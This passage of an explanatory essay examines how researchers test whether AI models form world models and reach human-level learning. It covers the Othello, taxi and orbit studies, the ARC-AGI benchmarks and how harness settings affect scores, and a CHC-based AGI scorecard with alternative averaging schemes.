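| Valid route, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 6% | 100% |

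By ordinary standards, the first network navigates very well. For pairs of places not in its training data, it found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when two routes reached the same corner on the way to the same destination, it nearly always treated them differently.

For the detours in the table, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, and made sure the destination could still be reached. The training routes averaged roughly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes would include at least one. The share of valid routes also fell by about a third, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make this network fail.

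Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. The map they show for the network trained on random routes has a street labelled north-west that runs east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To check whether occasional slips could explain these errors, they drew another map from correct directions with random errors added at the network's own error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

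The map with impossible streets came from the network that handled detours well. Even with a 50% chance of a detour at each turn, 93% of its routes were valid. The maps for the other two networks were also incoherent, so we can't tell from the maps alone which network will fail under detours. The compression and distinction tests are better predictors, because the networks that scored low on them were the ones that failed.

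The training data seem to matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two of the original Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well and could handle unexpected moves, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as it faced such moves. Random games and routes cover many situations that experts and efficient drivers avoid, so a network trained on them gets more information about the whole board or city.

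The taxi study also tested general-purpose LLMs on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored only 21% on this measure, called compression. These results come from models of 2023 and 2024 and a very small puzzle.

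### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton later derived those patterns from laws about masses and forces, which also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network to predict planets' positions as well as Kepler did, then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's laws.

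They trained a transformer on planetary positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little more, using examples of the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples to learn this.

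The network predicted forces poorly. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The search found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found the correct law from its predictions in all five samples.

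The test may seem unfair to the network, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The planet's positions therefore don't reveal its mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each solar system in the test. The masses in a system don't change, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its force predictions led to F ∝ m₁ / eʳ. In that formula the force at least falls with distance, but not as Newton's law requires.

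The study examines *inductive bias*, which is what a learner tends to assume when it has few examples. A world model sorts inputs into states. In Othello, two move lists belong to the same state if they produce the same board. The researchers retrain a network many times, each time on a small set of made-up answers that depend only on the state. If the network has the world model, it should give the same answer to any two inputs in the same state, including inputs it was not retrained on.

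A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Training had not made the model any more likely to generalise based on the state of the board. The trained model tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which were all it had to predict in training.

This result is compatible with the success of probes and interventions on Othello networks, because a network can use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it to learn something else. The same study contains evidence that some knowledge of the board carries over. When the researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello got 96% right, and the one without that earlier training got 75%.

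In an additional experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, then asked them to predict the force at the others, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

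### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these are easier to judge if we distinguish three tiers of understanding. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and the tiers differ in the kinds of things connected.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. A network does this with a feature, which is a direction in its space of activations that represents the thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large model from 2024. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude, asked about its own physical form, said that it was the bridge. They found the feature with a second network, which breaks activations down into a few features from a very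 large set. Researchers still debate how reliably this method finds the features that a model uses.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts. A model can store fixed facts in its weights. For example, when the bridge feature is active, the weights in the next part of the network can activate a feature for being in San Francisco. Other facts change while the model works, such as the state of the Othello board after each move.

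*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. Its mechanism is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular calculation. Beckmann and Queloz's main example comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a very small transformer to do addition in which the count returns to 0 at 113, much as the hours on a clock start again at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 126 − 113, or 13.

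At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%. The improvement happened only when the researchers penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over storing many answers.

The method treats numbers as angles. The network turns each number a into an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and adds two angles by the usual rules of trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Each possible answer c then gets a score of roughly

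Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with the sum taken over five values of k. For 55 + 71, every term equals 1 when c is 13. If the network used only k = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, which is too close to be safe. Using only k = 2 lowers the score for 14 to 0.994, but then 69 and 70 each score 0.998. Because the near misses differ from one value of k to another, adding the terms makes 13 stand out.

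The network began much like the LOOK-UP machine described earlier and ended much like EQUATION. On a model-based account, this is about as clear as a case of understanding can be, but the network was tiny and had only one simple rule to learn.

### Several methods at once

Large models also contain circuits, but these seldom work alone. Beckmann and Queloz describe an LLM as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and vary greatly in quality. Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining one mechanism that puts the total near 92, another that works out that it ends in 95, and a third that works out that the last digit is 5.

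The Othello network also combines a representation of the board with narrow rules for particular squares. Some of its neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common at that stage. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on the board representation, possibly because simpler rules are then good enough.

A model can contain the right mechanism and still give the wrong answer. Researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, along with other mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible. These other mechanisms can outweigh the circuit, so models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Chen and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a person's brain encodes Newton's law but the person commonly misapplies it.

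The mechanisms models use for reasoning and for recall are at least partly separable. Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically. If reasoning had consisted only of recalling stored text, it should have become worse too.

Beckmann and Queloz compare an LLM to a huge committee whose members mostly work in isolation, with no apparent central control. A more recent paper, cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI works internally, may complicate this picture. The paper, also from 2026, is titled *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, and a workspace of that kind would let separate mechanisms share their results. The circuits described here come from models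 of 2025 or earlier, so they show what such networks can contain but not how the leading models of late 2026 combine such circuits.

### Whether people would pass

None of the Othello, taxi and orbit studies gave its tests to people, so none measures how far the models are from human level. Kepler predicted orbits without knowing Newton's law of gravitation, so he would also fail a test for that law, as the network did. Most adults can catch a ball without being able to state any law of motion. If the baseline is an ordinary adult, the network's failure to find the law of gravity may not put it below human level.

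The detour test is probably easier for people. Someone who knows a city from a few regular journeys might draw a poor map of it and still find a way around a closed road. But a person can see street signs and notice a wrong turn, while the taxi networks received only the starting point, the destination and the turns taken so far. A fair comparison would need to limit people to the same information.

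Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts and on competing mental processes. They think the difference is that people can override a shortcut and look for simpler principles that explain more, and they quote Einstein on explaining the most facts from the fewest assumptions. That describes physics well, but it is a much poorer description of how most people reason about money or traffic. Comparing an average LLM answer with science at its best would repeat the mistake Buckner calls anthropofabulation. The ability to override a shortcut is a better basis for comparison, because researchers could test it in both people and machines.

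### No common scale

If understanding means having an accurate internal model, the distance to human level depends on what the system is supposed to understand. One network has found an exact rule for addition modulo 113, so a human could not do better. A network can represent the Othello board almost completely and use that representation to choose moves, though another network with the same design may not. How well a network represents Manhattan's streets depends on the routes in its training data. The orbit network shows no sign of having the right model of gravity, however well it predicts orbits.

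These results can't be combined into a single figure, because an error rate for probes, a compression score and a failure to recover a formula measure different things, and nobody has a rule for converting one into another. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026), which is mainly about systems that simulate physical environments, calls the evaluation of world models "a central and unresolved challenge".

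These tests also can't cover most of what people understand. Vafa and colleagues note that their method works only if someone first specifies the correct world model. That is easy for a board game and possible for a street map. Nobody can write down the correct model of a marriage, a court or an economy, so a researcher who found a representation of one inside an LLM would have nothing to check it against.

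## Learning something new, and the ARC tests

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under his definition, a system gets no credit for already playing a hundred games brilliantly, only for how quickly it learns the next one. His definition is also relevant to understanding, because Zhang and colleagues think the main difference between people and AI is that people can learn from their mistakes. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's proposal, give people and machines the same unfamiliar problems.

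### Skill and what it took to get it

Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge of it, or by training the program on so many examples that the test contains almost nothing new. A high score is then better evidence of the developers' efforts than of how the program would handle other tasks. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster may be unable to learn draughts.

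Besides the skill a system reaches, his formula uses three quantities:

- priors, or how much of the solution the system already has when it starts
- experience, or how much relevant information it receives while learning
- generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution it has to work out for itself because its training doesn't supply it

For each task, the formula roughly multiplies skill by generalisation difficulty and divides by the sum of priors and experience. It then averages the results over the tasks the tester cares about.

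The LOOK-UP table described earlier would score zero, however many falls it recorded, because it never generalises. The faster learner of the two chess masters in the Nature commentary would score higher, at least if both started with the same knowledge and practised at the same rate.

Nobody calculates the formula for a real system, because it measures priors, experience and difficulty by the length of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method can find those. The ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute. They are designed to use only knowledge that everyone has and to give everyone the same small amount of experience.

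### A puzzle with coloured squares

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, describes the tests in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output.

In the first pair of one public puzzle, the input is a six-by-six grid, all black except for six green squares. These form two overlapping diamonds, each around a single black square. In the output, those two black squares are yellow.

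The rule that fits every pair is to turn a black area yellow only if green completely encloses it, counting green squares that touch at a corner as joined. The first pair also fits a more obvious rule, that a black square turns yellow if it has green on all four sides, but in later pairs green surrounds larger black areas, which turn entirely yellow. The enclosure must be complete, because the black squares inside an outline with a gap stay black. The solver then applies the rule to a new input and has to get every square right.

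Solving this puzzle requires some idea of inside and outside but no schooling. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering the answers to other puzzles shouldn't help much. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but often combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-1.

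### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. The player knows which of these controls are available and that the goal is to win, but not what counts as winning. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

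One of the games, tu93, is a maze game with nine levels. A new player first has to press keys and watch what moves, what blocks the way and what ends the level. Guards and moving patrols add further rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, played this game when it was allowed to write and run code. It wrote one program to find a route through the maze, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened. In ordinary runs without these tools, it kept notes in its own shorthand on where things were and how they interacted.

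Such notes are easier to interpret than the Othello network's activations because anyone can read them and compare them with the game. They are good evidence that Astra forms explicit models of the games, though they may not include everything that guides its moves.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level the AI completes:

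level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 10, it scores 100%, and if it takes fewer, it can score up to 115%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero.

Later levels count for more, because they usually require everything learned so far. In a game with nine levels, like tu93, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 9, out of a total of 45. An AI that played the first eight levels perfectly and failed the last could score at most 36/45, or 80%. The final score is the average over all games.

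Counting actions measures experience in Chollet's sense fairly well, because each action gives the player a little more information about the game. It doesn't measure priors. A model may have read about thousands of video games before it starts, and the designers can only try to make that knowledge useless by avoiding familiar games, letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The count also leaves out reasoning, so an AI can reason at great length before each move without penalty. ARC Prize's main run of Astra cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while its human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

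### How the scores rose

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, scores on ARC-AGI-1 remained below 20% until 2024. Simply making language models bigger had not helped. The breakthrough came with models trained to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. The best models of late 2026 score 98.5%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in July 2026, and 95.0% for Astra.

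Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into ARC's colours, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. It adds that developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, so that few of the test puzzles are really new to it. The Foundation believes something like this happened with both grid tests, whether or not anyone intended it. If so, a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-2 still shows that a model can solve such puzzles, but by Chollet's definition it is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score from a person who has never seen one.

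The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, to make this kind of preparation harder. The table shows the best-known results on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Software around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Common harness |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Common harness |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Common harness |
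| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Common harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. These are single headline figures, so comparing them with Astra's 62.7% would be unreliable without knowing which harness produced them.

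The same list shows that "current AI" covers a very wide range. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can be very good at finding a rule from examples it is given and still be poor at gathering evidence itself.

### Remembering what one was thinking

Both scores come from the same Astra model, and they differ mostly because of what it could retain between moves. With the common harness, Astra kept only what it wrote down. The other harness preserved Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extended reasoning, well above its best result on the common harness.

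OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the record reached 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When they changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

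TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. For comparing Astra with people, though, the harness that preserves its reasoning seems fairer, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking.

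ARC Prize has good reason to be strict about other kinds of help. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The improvement depended on what the researchers knew about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet takes a similar position, rejecting software made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use.

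Heavy prompt optimisation is not a convincing explanation of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from outside researchers that Astra's record scores rely on it. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, and the second harness changed what Astra could remember without telling it how to play.

Neither harness tests whether the learning lasts. A person who has worked out a game can still play it next week. Astra keeps its notes only for a single game, so it will have to start again unless an outside system stores them. Zhang and colleagues could accept Astra's score and still want a test that retests the player later.

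### Which people Astra beat

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This is true in the sense that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while two of 14 finished one of the hardest. Adding up the published results, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

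Bigio and Sanders estimate from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible, since people who give up get nothing for the remaining levels and those who finish slowly lose marks because of the squaring.

The 100% mark is a much higher standard. An AI must finish every level of every game and do about as well as the human baseline on each level. To set a level's baseline, ARC Prize ranks only the people who completed it and uses the middle one, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even.

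How good Astra's result looks therefore depends a great deal on the comparison. Its 62.7% on the common harness is well short of the 100% mark but above the average tester's 48%. The comparison with the average tester probably favours the people, because their 48% is for the public games and the private ones are harder. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Even with the better settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below the average tester.

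In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum commenter complains that this scoring method guarantees humans a high result and comes close to testing only whether an AI matches the best of them. The first complaint is fair if people take "100%" for an average human score. The second is exaggerated, because ARC Prize has switched its baseline from the second-best player to the median, and an AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline still gets a quarter of the marks.

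The average may also underestimate what people can do. Testers had 90 minutes and received $5 for each game they solved, so they had a financial reason to abandon hard ones. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, although players could take at least 20. A LessWrong post on the previous test, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, makes the same point about that test's payments. But ARC Prize excluded some people who rushed through the games without much effort, which raises the human results.

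The grid tests raise the same issue. *H-ARC* (2024) found that people recruited online averaged 76.2% on one public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 64.2% on a harder one. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. An AI that scores 80% scores higher than the average person in that study but fails many puzzles that at least one person solved.

### The right answer by another rule

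Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues have asked whether models that solve ARC puzzles solve them the way people do. In 2023 she, Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard published ConceptARC, a set of puzzles easier than ARC's and grouped around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below. Each concept has ten puzzles that use it in different ways. Someone who has grasped the concept should solve most of them, while a trick that works for one will probably fail on another.

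In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues used these puzzles in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They asked each model for its rule as well as its output grid, and judged whether the rule expressed the concept the puzzle was about. When given the grids as text, some models were as accurate as people. But their rules expressed the intended concept less often than people's rules did, and more often relied on superficial patterns that happened to fit the examples.

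The puzzle with the green lines shows how this could happen. If every enclosed area in it were a single square, a solver could get full marks by thinking that black squares with four green neighbours turn yellow, without using the idea of enclosure. The mistake would only show up in a puzzle with a larger area.

In the terms used earlier, the models' answers were human-level, but their explanations were less than human-like. This difference could also affect later answers, since a rule that happens to fit a few examples is less likely to work elsewhere. When the models received pictures instead of text, their accuracy fell sharply, but they still often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Scoring only the grids would have overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with pictures.

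A stated rule isn't a perfect guide either, because people and models sometimes misdescribe how they reached an answer. The models Beger and colleagues tested also date from 2025. A player who has misunderstood an ARC-AGI-3 game usually gets stuck on a later level, so the game would expose some accidental rules, though not a wrong rule that works on every level.

### A test without people in it

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, objects to ARC for a different reason. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says such tests require a system to behave like a human, which isn't necessarily the same as being intelligent. He and his colleagues devised a test of abstraction and prediction, two abilities he considers more useful in science.

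The test treats abstraction as *compression*, which means finding a short description that reproduces the data. For example, the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 follow from the rule "square each whole number in turn", which also predicts 36. A list of random numbers has no such rule, so the shortest way to describe it is to write it out. Zenil's team gave LLMs increasingly complex problems of this kind.

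The models did poorly as problems became harder, even when the type of problem stayed the same. Some newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil thinks this is because companies optimise their models for tests based on human abilities. He concludes that LLMs piece together what they have seen before and cannot do anything new once that runs out, though he says they went further than he had expected.

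The results are evidence against the idea that models improve at everything together, but they don't show that the models are below human level. Zenil measures them against a flawless system, which he calls superintelligent and no person could match. People would also do worse as the sequences became more complex, and a comparison with humans would need to measure how much worse. His general conclusion is now hard to accept for the strongest models, because Astra has since worked out the rules of dozens of private games that their designers tried to make unlike anything published. Astra might still do badly on Zenil's sequences, since a game that lets the player experiment is a different problem from a list of numbers.

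His criticism of ARC matters less when the question is whether a machine has reached the human level, because any test of that has to involve people in some way. It would matter a great deal to anyone using ARC to decide whether a machine was intelligent at all.

### What happens when a test is used up

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, because the games in the ARC test are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite way to win, which is seldom true of the world outside. ARC Prize also says it made clear at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI's president, however, has said that he personally thinks "we're there", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

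In April 2026 ARC Prize published its human results with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later a model matched those results, but the match was not treated as proof of AGI. Critics can reasonably ask why failure on the test counted for more than success.

The two positions are consistent because the Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine falls short of that definition if there is even one skill that people learn easily and it can't learn. Success at 55 games rules out only those games as examples of such a skill. The definition has stayed the same while the tests have changed, so on this point the charge of moving the target is unfair.

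The charge is stronger when ARC scores are used to measure distance. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers look for whatever current models do worst compared with people, so a new version will start with a large gap even if the models have nearly caught up in most other respects. The 0.5% score of March 2026 covered only one kind of task, which the designers had chosen for its difficulty. Six months later the gap had nearly gone, but AI is unlikely to have covered almost the whole distance to human learning in that time.

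This approach would be most informative if the designers tried hard for years and could not find anything that people learn easily and machines don't. That would be good evidence that machines learn as well as people. ARC Prize is instead considering tests of whether AI can improve itself and produce open-ended innovations. These abilities may be worth measuring, but most people would fail the tests too, so failing them would not show that an AI is below the human level.

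## Scoring AI on the range of human abilities

The ARC tests focus on one ability, working out an unfamiliar rule. Psychologists who measure human intelligence test many others, including vocabulary, memory and reaction time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the psychologists' list of abilities into a 100-point scorecard for AI. Only about 5 points depend on puzzles like ARC's, so even Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 would add little to a model's total.

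The scorecard was created by 33 people, including Gary Marcus, who also co-wrote the reply to the Nature article, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the list. They set out to measure general intelligence. If understanding is defined by ability, much of the scorecard also bears on understanding, because it tests what a system can do across many subjects.

### How psychologists arrived at the list

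The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory rests on a century of *factor analysis*, a statistical method that explains many correlations by a few unobserved quantities called factors. Researchers give a large group of people dozens of tests and see which scores correlate. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to have good general knowledge, and people who can rotate shapes in their heads tend to be good at fitting shapes together.

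In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is

x = λF + e,

where F is the person's level on the factor, λ is the test's *loading*, or how strongly its scores depend on the factor, and e is everything peculiar to that test. If x and F are on a standard scale, two tests of the same factor have a correlation of λ₁ × λ₂. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would give a correlation of 0.56. Researchers work in the other direction, starting from the correlations and looking for a small set of factors and loadings that would produce them.

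The factors also correlate with each other. Suppose a vocabulary test and a shape-rotation test each load 0.8 on their own factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. The tests would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.32. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*.

CHC theory therefore has three levels: dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list, at the bottom; broad abilities, such as working memory, above them; and a single general factor, g, at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human tests, which already defines it.

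### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these into ten abilities, based on the broad abilities of CHC theory, and give each one 10% of the total score. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure only mental abilities.

| Ability | Examples of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
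|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | School exams, common sense, popular culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Pronoun problems, essays, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic problems, visual patterns, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 2% | 4% |
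| Storing long-term memories | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing pictures, rotating shapes, drawing diagrams | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal, copying text | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

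An earlier version scored GPT-5 at 58% overall. At least 12 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from handling images and sound. GPT-4 scored zero on both, though it could already write essays as well as the scorecard requires.

*A Definition of AGI* sets pass marks for many of the tasks. For full marks in science, a model needs the top grade in at least two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American school students take for university credit. For writing, it needs 4 out of 6 on essay questions from an American graduate school entrance exam. For sentence-level reading, a score above 85% on WinoGrande counts as strong evidence of proficiency, although Kocijan and colleagues did not accept higher scores than that as a sign of understanding.

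On-the-spot reasoning is tested partly with Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one missing. The researchers use two private sets and present each in both pictures and words. A model gets no marks if it does worse than the average person, half marks if it scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and full marks above that. Another task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player has to work out a sorting rule by being told "right" or "wrong", then notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 got no marks for this task.

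The pass marks make the "well-educated adult" an unusually accomplished person. Someone at the 80th percentile on Raven's matrices gets only half marks, and full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say 100% represents mastery of everything on the scorecard, not just a university degree. They scored only the two models, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would get. If a typical graduate scored 75%, GPT-5 would be 18 points behind them, compared with the 43 points that separate it from 100%.

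Ability beyond the pass mark also adds nothing to the score. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems can't score higher there. This cap prevents a superhuman strength from offsetting a weakness elsewhere, but it also means some of the most impressive recent progress doesn't raise the total.

An August 2026 copy of the Hendrycks and colleagues website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, and there seems to be no official score for any model released in 2026. Anyone can grade a newer model using the published descriptions, but graders may disagree about the less precisely described tasks, and they would have to replace the private Raven's matrices with their own.

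### Whether notes count as memory

GPT-5 scored zero on the memory storage tasks, which test whether a model remembers things from earlier occasions. A tester might ask for the name of someone the model met yesterday, or for a balance sheet in the format they agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 can still refer back to the beginning of a conversation, because it can use anything in its *context window*, the material a model can take in at once. It got full marks for reading long documents.

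Developers often work around this by putting old material back into the context window or having the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They say that long contexts take a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that build up material over days or weeks. They also argue that search hides two separate problems: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experience that it can update.

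Most of these objections are about how badly current workarounds perform, so they would be much weaker if a model with a good note-taking system could keep track of a project for months. Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to additions as such, since they suggest that a proper memory might be an added module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

The case for counting memory tools is that people use the whole system, not just the network inside it. If an assistant saves a grocery list on Monday and produces it on Friday, it has done what one of the storage tasks requires. Chen and colleagues also treat questions about a model with tools as legitimate. The scorecard is inconsistent about tools, allowing internet searches for questions about current affairs but banning tools for common sense and arithmetic.

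People take memory tests without a notebook. Testers could make the comparison fair by giving them one, but the test would then measure a different ability. Notes also can't replace every kind of memory. They can hold an address or a list of steps, but someone who has practised a procedure for a month may have improved in ways that are hard to write down.

Whether to count the tools depends on the purpose of the score. An employer who wants a system to run a month-long project should test it with its memory tools, while a scientist who studies what the network can learn should test it without them. If GPT-5 had earned full marks for storage with such tools, its total would have been 67%.

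### Averaging an uneven profile

The AGI Score is the arithmetic mean of a system's scores for each ability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strengths in some abilities make up for complete failures in others. He thinks a generally intelligent system needs adequate ability in every area, because a severe weakness in one limits what it can do with the others. In people, for example, reasoning depends on working memory.

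Other kinds of mean penalise imbalance. For two abilities with scores of 90% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 50%. The *geometric mean*, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30%. The *harmonic mean*, 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10), is only 18%. All three belong to one family. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the general formula is

M_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more a weak ability lowers the result. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

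Fourati does not choose one value of p. His *coherence-based measure* is the average of M_p over all values from −1 to 1:

½ ∫₋₁¹ M_p dp.

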